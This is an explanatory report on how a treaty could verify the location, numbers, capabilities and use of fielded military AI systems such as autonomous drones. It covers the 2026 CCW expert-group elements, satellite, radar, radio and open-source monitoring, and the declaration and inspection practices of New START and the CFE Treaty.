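# Verifying where and how military AI systems are fielded under arms control

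## What would a treaty on fielded military AI have to verify?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons states hold, where they keep them or how they use them. Verification means collecting and judging information to decide whether a party is meeting its obligations. Monitoring is the collecting part, done with satellites, sensors, inspectors or records. A military AI system is fielded once units have received it and can take it into operations. Verifying a treaty on fielded systems would mean confirming where they are, how many there are and how armed forces use them. No treaty in force does this, and most of the methods under discussion are proposals or practices carried over from nuclear, chemical and conventional arms control.

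A military AI system is a weapon, vehicle or software tool in which AI performs a task such as navigation, target recognition or planning. Public debate has centred on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots" and which select and attack targets after activation without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. With a remotely operated weapon, a human operator chooses each target and commands the attack, often over a video link. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments to people who then decide, for example by ranking buildings for an officer to approve. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, such as a warship's defensive gun that can fire by itself at incoming missiles on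 fixed rules.

### How much certainty is enough

No monitoring system catches every violation, so negotiators need a standard for how much detection is enough. The best-known standard comes from Paul Nitze, a US arms control negotiator who defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty before the Senate in 1988. Nitze considered verification effective if one side can detect a militarily significant violation by the other in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

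Nitze's test depends on both the size of a violation and how quickly a state could carry it out. Small violations are tolerable, since a dozen hidden autonomous drones would change little in a war between large armies, while ten thousand might change a good deal. Inspections must also be frequent enough to give the other side time to react. A yearly inspection does that if a state needs two years to build a forbidden force. But if the state can make ten thousand piloted drones autonomous by loading new software over a weekend, a yearly inspection fails the test even when the inspectors make no mistakes.

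Nitze had nuclear forces in mind, and his standard fits autonomous weapons imperfectly, partly because much of the case for regulating these weapons is humanitarian. A single unlawful attack on a village matters to the people there even if it doesn't shift the military balance, so a treaty meant to protect civilians would also need a way to establish what happened in individual attacks.

### One brigade's drones

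Suppose a treaty allows remotely operated strike drones, bans autonomous ones and caps the number of drones near a border. A brigade, an army formation of a few thousand soldiers, declares 600 strike drones in two depots, all remotely operated. To check whether the brigade is complying, another party has to find out four separate things: where the drones are, how many exist, whether they can attack without a human operator, and how the brigade used them in a given attack.

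To verify location, the other party can start with national technical means, its own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without the brigade's cooperation. Satellites can photograph depots, but a picture of a roof is poor evidence of what is stored under it, and a small drone can be moved in the back of a van. A photograph also shows only what was true when it was taken.

Counting the drones requires an on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, provided for both satellite monitoring and visits of this kind. Inspectors who open every crate in both depots can confirm that 600 drones are there, but not that there are no others in a barn forty kilometres away. To verify the total, they must also search, or be able to search, places the brigade did not declare.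 In wartime the total would also keep changing as the brigade used up drones and received replacements.

The photograph and the count don't show what the drones can do. An inspector who picks up one of them finds a camera, a processor, a radio and a warhead, which a piloted drone with some onboard guidance would also contain. The drone's capability depends on its software. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from data that changes if the data change and does not reveal them, might help. If the brigade had earlier declared the hash of its approved software, an inspector could compute the hash of the copy on the drone and compare the two. A match would show that the software is the declared version, but someone would still have to establish what that version does.

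Finally, a treaty would have to verify how the systems were used. Suppose one of the drones destroyed a truck on a particular road at night. Full knowledge of its software would not show whether an operator chose the truck, because a drone that can attack on its own can also be flown by a pilot. That would take evidence from the strike itself, such as the operator's commands, the video feed, radio traffic and perhaps the wreckage, which outsiders seldom have. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

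The brigade could therefore report every location and number truthfully and still break the treaty by switching on an autonomous mode. It could also hold drones with such a mode and never use it, which would violate a ban on possession but not a ban on use. The wording of a treaty's central prohibition determines which of these facts the parties have to establish.

### Why software makes this hard

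Older arms control mostly dealt with objects whose forbidden property was visible from the outside. An inspector can measure a ballistic missile's length and diameter, but autonomy has no physical dimensions to measure.

On a drone with an image tracker, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The drone counts as remotely operated because a human chose the target. If the same software instead marks the first vehicle that matches a stored description of military vehicles, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. Its airframe, camera, processor and warhead are unchanged, and the difference may be a single setting or a file that a technician loads in minutes.

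Operators can also change a setting back before inspectors arrive. Copying software costs almost nothing, so one forbidden program can spread through a whole fleet without a factory, shipment or test range that satellites could detect. Inspectors can apply a clean result from one drone to another only if they have some assurance that both run the same code.

All definitions of autonomous weapons have this problem because they describe what a system does. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) compares several and quotes wording that in each case describes a system that selects and engages targets without human intervention. The definition that matters most at present comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September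 2026, the chair of the CCW's expert group explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

That choice prevents a state from exempting a drone by saying that it built the drone for pilots. It also makes the definition depend on the fact that is hardest to see from outside. On a plain reading, the brigade's drones would count as autonomous weapons if their software could find and attack targets alone, even if pilots flew every mission. A treaty that relied on this definition would also need to answer the harder question of whether a drone counts if it lacks the software today but could run it after an update.

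The chair added that a particular formation counts as a "specific group of targets" if the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have identified it themselves. A category of targets, within which the system decides what to hit, does not count and so does not take a system outside the definition. The definition may therefore cover a drone sent to look for tanks but not a drone with identical software sent against one tank company that officers have identified. An inspector would need the mission orders to tell the two apart.

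### What the CCW elements contain

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to agree on "elements of an instrument", the building blocks of a possible set of rules. States left the legal nature of those rules open. The convention's 128 parties reached consensus on these elements on the night of 4 September 2026 (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026).

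The group's draft from nine months earlier, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what kind of obligations a verifier would have to check. It prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To secure this, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and ensure it can be switched off or will disable itself. Most of these provisions concern use. To learn whether the brigade kept a drone inside its permitted area, for example, an outsider would need the record of that mission. The provisions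 on mission parameters and deactivation concern capability, and checking them would mean examining the weapon.

The draft has very little on who would do the checking, and the words "verification", "inspection" and "declaration" do not appear in it. States should review the legality of new weapons, and the draft encourages them to exchange their practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken humanitarian law, but a government could meet this requirement with a report that stays inside its defence ministry.

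One paragraph of the draft did cover what states own. It would have them refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for the minimum quantity needed for training and for developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that when this was discussed with observers in January, the chair said the exception came from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans such munitions. One participant replied that the draft had copied the exception but not that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations.

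The limit on stockpiles was the draft's only rule for which numbers and storage sites matter. The chair removed that paragraph on 3 September, the day before adoption. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The chair suggested that future negotiations might return to the point. In the same revision, the chair reduced a paragraph near the end of the text to its essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters. The December draft had placed the duty to investigate incidents in that part of the text.

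The adopted version seems no stronger in this respect. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, includes the chair's summary of the agreed elements. These are a definition, the application of humanitarian law with related prohibitions, a requirement of human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The summary does not mention declarations, inspections, or an international treaty organisation to receive declarations and send inspectors.

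There is a reasonable case for leaving verification out at this stage. The CCW has always worked mainly by setting rules of conduct and trusting states to apply them, and its 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system. A demand for inspections could also have broken the group's consensus. But autonomous drones may become central to states' war plans, which blinding lasers never did. A state that expects its rival to gain from cheating, and has no way to detect it, has a strong reason to keep the forbidden option ready for itself.

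### The November 2026 mandate and the states behind it

The elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. The conference gave the expert group two more years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the mandate omits it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

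The United States opposed a binding agreement. At the September meeting, its delegation praised the new definition and asked for a multi-year mandate to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their legal obligations, which it described as a confidence-building and transparency measure. Of all the major powers' suggestions, this comes closest to monitoring. The exchanges could reveal how an army trains its operators or reviews its weapons, but they would not establish where any drone is or what it can do.

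Russia also opposed binding rules. It told the same meeting that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. If each state did so, inspectors would have no common standard to apply, since two armies could run their drones in opposite ways and both comply.

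A large majority of states takes the other side. *Working paper* (2025), which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted on behalf of a wider group of states, declared the group ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the draft text. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states holding that position by August 2026, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Around 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon at the November conference, where Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the opponents. CCW decisions require consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty mandate.

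These states were unhappy with the September text, but their complaints were not about verification. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of elements that would protect victims and guide human control in practice. Switzerland still wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with politically binding commitments.

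The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and aids victims of war, also wants a binding treaty. Its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations and proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, which would exclude a civilian bus that had carried soldiers for a day. Compliance with both rules would depend largely on the target descriptions stored in a weapon's software. The ICRC proposed no way to check those descriptions, but it supported the draft's requirement that the operation of such weapons be traceable, which could at least leave records for investigators.

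Before the report was adopted on 4 September, Türkiye's delegation stated for the record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Source code and training data are among the most direct evidence of what a drone can do without its operator, but an enemy could also use them to learn how to defeat the drone. This conflict is known as the transparency–security trade-off.

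## What can be seen from outside, without the owner's help?

Monitoring from outside avoids much of the transparency–security trade-off. States photograph their rivals' bases from orbit with or without a treaty, so an agreement that relies on those satellites exposes nothing new. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) concludes that states find such agreements easier to sign, and that the more they can detect on their own, the more kinds of weapons they might agree to limit.

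The nuclear record is fairly encouraging about what can be verified from outside. Morić and Korda (2025) note in *Inspections without Inspectors* that Washington and Moscow followed SALT II, a 1979 agreement on missile launchers and bombers, until 1986 without any on-site inspections. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its part in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above that treaty's limits. But those agreements covered silos, submarines and heavy bombers, which are easier to see from outside than a military AI system small enough to fit in a rucksack.

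### Optical satellites

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Operators usually state its resolution as the width of ground that one pixel covers. The WorldView Legion satellites of Vantor, a US company, have 30-centimetre-class resolution and can pass over the same area up to 15 times a day, according to Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* (2026). Vantor plans a fleet of 40-centimetre satellites from 2027 that would pass over the same area every 15 minutes, and two 20-centimetre satellites as early as 2029.

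One company, Albedo, has tried to reach a resolution of 10 centimetres and fallen short. It launched its first satellite in March 2025, but the gyroscopes that steered it failed. According to Albedo's *Clarity-1* (2026), the early pictures were good enough to make out cars, and the company lost contact with the satellite nine months into the mission. Payload reports that Albedo has given up selling imagery. Governments have had this resolution for years. In 2019 President Trump posted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts used the shadows and viewing angle to trace the photograph to a US spy satellite. Morić and Korda estimate that satellite's resolution at 10 centimetres or better.

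An analyst needs several pixels to recognise an object. US imagery analysts use a rating scale that matches tasks to ground resolution, roughly the smallest gap between two objects that an image can show. The examples below come from IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022).

| Ground resolution | Task possible with an optical image | Task possible with a radar image |
|---|---|---|
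| 1.2–2.5 m | Identify large fighter aircraft by type | Tell a large helicopter from a medium-sized aeroplane |
| 0.75–1.2 m | Identify deployed short-range missile systems by type | Count medium-sized helicopters |
| 0.40–0.75 m | Tell a saloon car from an estate car | Tell a tank from a small support vehicle |
| 0.20–0.40 m | Identify fittings on a fighter-sized aircraft | Identify small fighter aircraft by type |
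| 0.10–0.20 m | Identify a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile | Tell two Soviet helicopter models apart by their fuselages |
| Under 0.10 m | Read a truck's registration number | Identify armoured personnel carriers by type |

The scale dates from the 1990s and lists no drones, but it gives a fair idea of the sizes involved. Commercial optical images can support claims about the type, number and position of vehicles and aircraft standing in the open, and about construction, such as a new hangar or a larger factory.

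Satellites can also miss activity that happens between passes. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that crews need about 12 hours to load a large Russian missile into its silo, so even a few passes a day would probably observe the loading. Soldiers could empty a small drone depot into a truck in well under an hour. Satellite orbits are predictable, and a state that knows when satellites will pass can load the truck between passes.

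### Radar satellites

Synthetic aperture radar satellites send out microwave pulses and combine the echoes collected along their path into a sharp image. They work at night and through cloud, and metal objects stand out in the images. ICEYE (2025), a Finnish company, sells radar images with a resolution of up to 16 centimetres. It had launched 82 satellites by 2026, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). Rozouvan and Barreira (2026) report in *Iceye launches six new SAR satellites* that the six launched in March 2026 included some for the Polish armed forces and the Portuguese air force. National technical means therefore no longer belong only to the largest powers.

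Radar images are harder to read than photographs of the same resolution. At a resolution of 20 to 40 centimetres, an analyst can pick out fittings on a fighter in an optical image, but in a radar image can only tell which fighter it is. Radar is particularly useful for comparing a site over time, because an algorithm can overlay images from two passes and mark what has changed. Morić and Korda show this with images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, where the comparison revealed which aircraft had moved. Such comparisons support claims about activity, for example that a supposedly empty depot received vehicles on a cloudy night.

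### Radio signals

Satellites flying in formation can also locate a transmitter by comparing how its signal reaches each of them. Spy agencies once kept this ability secret, but companies such as HawkEye 360 now sell it. SpaceNews describes its use to find GPS jammers in Ukraine and ships that have switched off their tracking beacons. In August 2026 the NRO, which runs US spy satellites, announced a contract with HawkEye 360 for operational use of such data (NRO, 2026).

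Satellites can locate even a small object by its radio signals if it transmits strongly enough, but the positions are rough. According to New Space Economy, HawkEye 360 says it can locate a GPS spoofer, which broadcasts false navigation signals, to within kilometres. That is enough to show that a drone unit is probably operating near a certain town, but not which building it uses. A small drone's control signal is also far weaker than a jammer's. Aircraft, ships and ground stations close to the border can pick up weaker signals than satellites can, but only within their range.

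Radio monitoring is more useful than imagery for judging whether a drone is autonomous, because a remotely operated drone needs a link to its pilot. If a drone flies twenty kilometres in radio silence and hits a moving truck, it may have chosen the truck itself. But some piloted drones trail a fibre-optic cable and emit no control signal, and others lock onto a target that a person marked before the link broke. Nor does a radio signal prove that a person is in control, since an autonomous drone may send video home throughout its flight. Signals can give investigators a reason to ask questions, but they can't establish whether a person or the drone chose the target.

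### Open sources

Governments and soldiers also publish a lot about their own forces. A procurement notice may give a drone's model, quantity, delivery date and sometimes the function the army is paying for, such as automatic target recognition. Exercise footage can show which unit has a system, how many drones it launches together and how many people control them. Unit newsletters and soldiers' posts can show when a weapon left trials and reached the troops. Unlike satellite images, these sources are not limited to objects large enough to see from orbit, so a notice can describe software as clearly as ships.

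Outsiders have made major discoveries with public material. Morić and Korda note that in 2021 several non-governmental teams used satellite images to find hundreds of new missile silos under construction in northern China. A January 2026 guest post on Arms Control Wonk, a specialist blog, discussed how to recognise the tall garages of China's missile force. Such findings also have a diplomatic advantage. Vaynman observes that anyone can examine a commercial image, whereas a government that accuses another on the basis of secret intelligence is in effect asking to be trusted.

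For military AI, open sources mostly support claims about peacetime deployment, namely that an army bought a system and that a named unit has it. They are much weaker evidence of how many systems are fielded and what the software does. Ordered systems may not have been delivered, and manufacturers have a strong incentive to call a product autonomous when it only holds a course. Film of one operator launching fifty drones at fifty targets does not prove autonomy, because the drones may have been flying to coordinates that a planner entered beforehand. Open sources also reveal far more about a state with public budgets and a free press than about one that jails people for photographing a barracks, so if a treaty relied on them, some parties would be watched much more closely than others.

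### An airbase drone and a quadcopter in a crate

A large armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has a wingspan of about 20 metres. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, its wings span about 67 pixels, and an analyst can identify the type from its outline. The aircraft needs a runway, a hangar, fuel and a ground station with antennas. Radar can show whether it moved overnight, and procurement papers may list how many the air force bought. Over several months, an outside observer could estimate fairly well how many the base holds, even if some are always indoors.

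A strike quadcopter measuring 30 centimetres across would fill a single pixel of the same image if someone left it on open ground. Even a spy satellite with 10-centimetre resolution would show it as only three pixels by three, too few to distinguish it from other objects of that size. In a crate, it would not be visible. It needs no runway, and its radio is off until someone flies it. Six hundred boxes measuring 40 by 40 by 20 centimetres take up about 19 cubic metres, so one lorry could carry the whole stock of the brigade in the earlier example. Satellites might photograph the lorry, but the image would not show whether it was carrying drones or rations.

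Better satellites won't do much to close this gap, because even the sharpest image can't show what is under a closed lid. They will help more with medium-sized systems, such as uncrewed boats, ground vehicles and drones the size of a light aircraft.

### AI that reads the images

Satellites pass every few minutes and take more pictures than any staff of analysts could look at. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from a US think tank on technology and national security, calls computer vision for tracking vehicles, ships and launchers mature and attributes its limited use to slow adoption. Morić and Korda propose monitoring nuclear bombers with an algorithm that detects, classifies and counts aircraft in radar images, then directs sharper optical satellites to the ones that matter. No treaty uses such a system yet, but they have demonstrated detection and classification on radar images of Dyagilevo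 from 2020.

Measured error rates are scarce. ICEYE says its product detects and classifies vessels, aircraft and vehicles with better than 90% accuracy, but this manufacturer's figure does not separate missed objects from false alarms. The distinction matters when the objects being sought are rare. Suppose a region holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers limited by a treaty, and the software labels 90% of each group correctly. It would find 90 launchers and flag 990 other vehicles by mistake, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Analysts could check the alarms against sharper images, but nothing would prompt them to look for the ten launchers the software missed.

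Researchers working on the harder cases sound less confident than SCSP. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) describes telling military vehicle types apart in radar images as a critical challenge, especially in complex surroundings. *SAMChat* (2025) trained a small model to recognise anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images and included civilian scenes to check for false alarms. The general-purpose model that wrote the captions failed to identify anything military in some images that a human expert had labelled military. Fixed missile sites are among the easier targets to train on because they have distinctive layouts and known coordinates. There would be few examples of a new type of drone launcher to train on.

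Tests can also overstate a model's accuracy if its training and test images come from the same places. In *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports that Binghamton University researchers ran into this problem when they used AI to find landmines in aerial images, and that their results showed the importance of testing on data from outside the training sample. The problem is worse in arms control because a cheating state will deliberately change how its equipment looks. Vaynman expects AI to speed up analysis but lists unexpected failures and new ways of fooling it among the drawbacks.

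A related danger is that someone could forge a picture of a secret drone base or dismiss a genuine one as fake. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compared methods of detecting fakes, using about 134,000 real and AI-generated satellite images. The fakes can contain repeated textures and abrupt changes in terrain. A treaty organisation would do better to get images directly from several satellite operators than to rely on finding such flaws in pictures from a party to a dispute.

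### Why none of this reveals the software

All these sensors respond to physical effects. A vehicle reflects light and microwaves, a factory needs roads and power lines, and a test range has targets, cameras and craters. The software on a parked drone has no such effect. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the algorithm that uses images from an autonomous vehicle's cameras may not be visible even when the cameras are.

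*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example of weapons that looked alike from outside, the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it permitted. Inspectors could tell them apart with neutron detectors because the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Software has no emission comparable to a warhead's neutrons. Remote sensing can show that a unit has drones that could carry autonomous software, but someone has to examine the drones or their records to find out whether they do.

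### Would testing give a programme away?

The development of an autonomous weapon may be visible from outside even if the finished weapon reveals nothing. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for a scientists' group that campaigns for robot arms control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under full autonomous control. They expect that states would struggle to hide activity on that scale, especially once a treaty made it a clear violation.

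The argument for detection from outside is sound for large, new systems in peacetime. Developers of a swarm of several hundred drones have to fly them together at some point, because simulations leave out wind, dust and radio interference. These tests need space, crews and repeated flights, and satellites can photograph the site. It would be suspicious if radio monitoring also picked up hundreds of drones in the air but hardly any control links. A large programme also employs many people, any of whom might reveal it.

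It is much less convincing in a war like the one in Ukraine, where developers send new guidance software to front-line units and revise it after seeing the results. A trial there is one of thousands of sorties, flown against real targets, with no test range or observation tower to distinguish it. Developers can also test the software without letting it attack, by running it on a drone that a pilot is flying, having it mark targets, and comparing its choices with the pilot's afterwards. From outside, that flight looks like any other piloted mission. Recordings from ordinary piloted missions can also serve as training data.

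Gubrud and Altmann anticipated part of this problem when they warned that states might secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons declared to be under human control. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's code contains no such option. Their point about testing therefore seems strongest for weapons that few states are close to fielding and weakest for the small drones that armies already own in large numbers. Much of the testing of those drones has already taken place in the war, in plain view, under cover of permitted flights.

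### Limiting visible features

If outsiders can measure a weapon's physical features but not its software, a treaty could regulate those features. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting ones that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance, payload and warhead. Parties could then install whatever software they liked. A treaty could also limit range, though observers would have to infer it from a drone's size and flights.

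In several treaties, Cold War negotiators similarly limited or banned whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. The INF Treaty, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up both conventional and nuclear ground-launched missiles within the banned ranges.

The drawback is that the rule also bans weapons nobody meant to ban. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of states that worry about swarms of small drones hunting people and so prohibit all small armed drones, including those with a pilot choosing every target. Gubrud and Altmann likewise judged that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify through on-site inspections, since most such vehicles have no room for a crew. Under either rule the brigade would lose all 600 of its drones,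 even though every one was remotely operated. That loss might have been worth discussing in 2013, but armies that now depend on piloted drones are unlikely to accept it. Lamberth and Scharre also found, in their survey of past agreements, that arms control most often succeeds with weapons of modest military value.

Their example, the small armed drone, is also hard to monitor remotely. Its features can be seen only from close by, and a soldier can arm a commercial quadcopter by strapping a grenade to it. Limits on visible features suit bigger machines better. Satellites could help check a cap on armed drones with wingspans above, say, ten metres, and a state that wanted to exceed the cap would have to build more aircraft, which takes months or years. Monitoring such a cap would come reasonably close to Nitze's standard of detecting a significant violation in time to respond, but these larger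 drones are the part of the force least relevant to the worry about cheap swarms.

### Limiting visible behaviour

Lamberth and Scharre also discuss rules for a system's observable behavior. Their example is a code of conduct for autonomous warships near other vessels, which might include agreed signals that an armed ship is about to escalate. The closest precedent is the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required crews to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them.

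A rule on how an autonomous ship behaves can be checked without inspectors. If the ship must stay 500 metres from a foreign vessel and comes within 200, the foreign crew has a radar track and a video of it. The same distance applies whichever algorithm was steering and whether or not an officer ashore had taken over, so nobody has to establish either. Unlike a ban on features, the rule also lets both navies keep their ships.

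Observing a system's behavior works only where another party is present to see it. Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival could probably not observe whether a state kept a limit on AI in nuclear command, and the same is true of most of what happens inside a country's own borders. They also acknowledge that a software update can quickly change how a system behaves. A year of careful sailing by a navy's AI-controlled ships is evidence only about the software they ran that year, because the navy could load different software across its fleet the night before an attack.

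How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Two navies that want to avoid an accidental collision or a misread manoeuvre both gain from keeping their ships predictable, so neither has much reason to program them to behave worse in peacetime. An incidents agreement could therefore be useful for autonomous ships, and perhaps for large drones in international airspace, with the monitoring that states already have. It would do very little to protect against a planned surprise attack.

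## How can declared systems be counted and located?

Analysts can count bombers parked outdoors from satellite images, but counting anything smaller, or anything kept indoors, has to start with what the owner says it has. Past treaties therefore required each party to make a declaration, a formal statement of what it held and where, and to send notices when the facts changed. Inspectors arrived at short notice, picked a site and compared what they found there with the declaration.

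A declaration is useful even when the state making it might be cheating, because it gives the other parties a specific claim to contradict. Suppose an army declares that it keeps strike drones at only two depots, and a defector then reveals 300 of them in a barn somewhere else. Those drones are a violation, and the other parties can show it without counting the rest of the army's drones. If the army had never declared its drones, the same discovery would prove very little.

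### New START put a number on every missile

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the most exact version of this cycle. The treaty, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The two governments kept a shared database of these weapons, updated it every six months, and reported most changes within five days.

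Counting rules settled in advance many points that inspectors and hosts might have argued over. A new missile counted from the moment it first left its factory. Missiles counted for the warheads they actually carried, but every deployed bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. Many missiles travel in a sealed tube called a launch canister. Each canister counted as holding a missile from the day it left the factory until the missile was fired or removed for elimination, so inspectors didn't have to open canisters to count missiles. For missiles stored in separate stages, the first stage counted as the missile.

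Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier. According to the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner chose its size and applied it with its own technology, but could not change the identifier afterwards. If a missile was in a canister, the owner marked the first stage and repeated the code on the canister. Inspectors could read the codes at a base and check them against the database. If a base had borrowed a missile from elsewhere to make up its numbers, or hidden a new one among the old, the codes would not have matched.

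Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at places such as storage sites and repair plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* compares this with the 28 short-notice inspections allowed under its 1991 predecessor, START I, and notes that inspectors could gather in one New START visit what had previously taken two. Inspectors announced their arrival at least 32 hours ahead but named the site only after landing, and had to do so within four hours. The host then had to restrict movements at the site and get the team there within 24 hours.

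### The CFE Treaty counted by unit

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed by 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states in 1990, applied the cycle to far more weapons. Under the combined ceilings set out in the official British edition, HMSO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the two groups could keep a total of 157,600 items: 40,000 tanks, 40,000 artillery pieces, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 4,000 attack helicopters and 13,600 combat aircraft.

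Because there were so many weapons, the parties declared quantities instead of listing each one. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required every state to report, each 15 December, how many weapons of each type its units held, down to the brigade or regiment. The report also had to give the coordinates of each unit's peacetime location. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more, the state had five days to tell all the others.

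Inspectors then checked a share of these entries. The treaty based inspection quotas on "objects of verification", each usually a brigade-sized formation or a storage site that held weapons limited by the treaty. The *Protocol on Inspection* required each state to accept inspections of 20 per cent of its objects in the first 120 days, 10 per cent in each of the three years of reductions, 20 per cent in the next 120 days, and 15 per cent a year thereafter. No state could refuse an inspection of a declared site.

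| | New START | CFE Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What parties declared | Each missile, launcher and bomber | Numbers by type, unit and site |
| Individual identifiers | Yes, on missiles and bombers | No |
| Regular data exchange | Every six months | Every year |
| Inspection quota | 18 a year for each side | 15% of a state's objects of verification a year, after the early phases |
| Notice before inspectors land | 32 hours | 36 hours |
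| Inspectors name the site | Within 4 hours of landing | 1 to 16 hours after landing |
| Inspectors reach the site | Within 24 hours of naming it | Normally within 9 hours of naming it |

The CFE negotiators expected weapons to move around, and they wrote a rule for this that would also suit drones. When inspectors arrived, the hosts had to explain any difference between the declared number and the number present, and say where any missing tanks were. If more than 15 per cent were missing, the inspectors could go straight to that location and look. A unit could be away on exercise without breaking the rules, but inventing an exercise to explain a gap was risky.

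The treaty provided for challenge inspections of undeclared places. A team could ask to search an area of up to 65 square kilometres, and each state had to set aside part of its quota for such requests. The host could refuse, which would have looked suspicious but would not have shown what was in the area.

### How the two treaties ended

The CFE Treaty achieved large cuts before it failed. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, recorded that by the end of March 1995 NATO countries had made 90 per cent of the cuts due that November, and the Eastern group 70 per cent. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, in a dispute over a revised version of the treaty that NATO states had not ratified. The other parties kept exchanging data for years, and the UK Ministry of Defence (2015) was still publishing British and other nations' holdings as of each 1 January. Russia formally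 withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

New START also stopped working in stages. Inspections stopped with the pandemic pause of spring 2020, and without them neither side could count the warheads on any particular missile the other side had. The data exchange stopped in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the breakdown to that year. The treaty allowed an extension of no more than five years, which the two sides used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

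Some of the limits may have outlasted the treaty informally. Wolf's *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* (2026) reported that, in the week after the treaty expired, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. There had been talks on a joint arrangement of this kind, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that press reports did not say whether it would include verification. Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ (Kommersant), reported that the two governments were not in dialogue and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the leaders of all three countries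 agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. That agreement does not restore the database or the visits.

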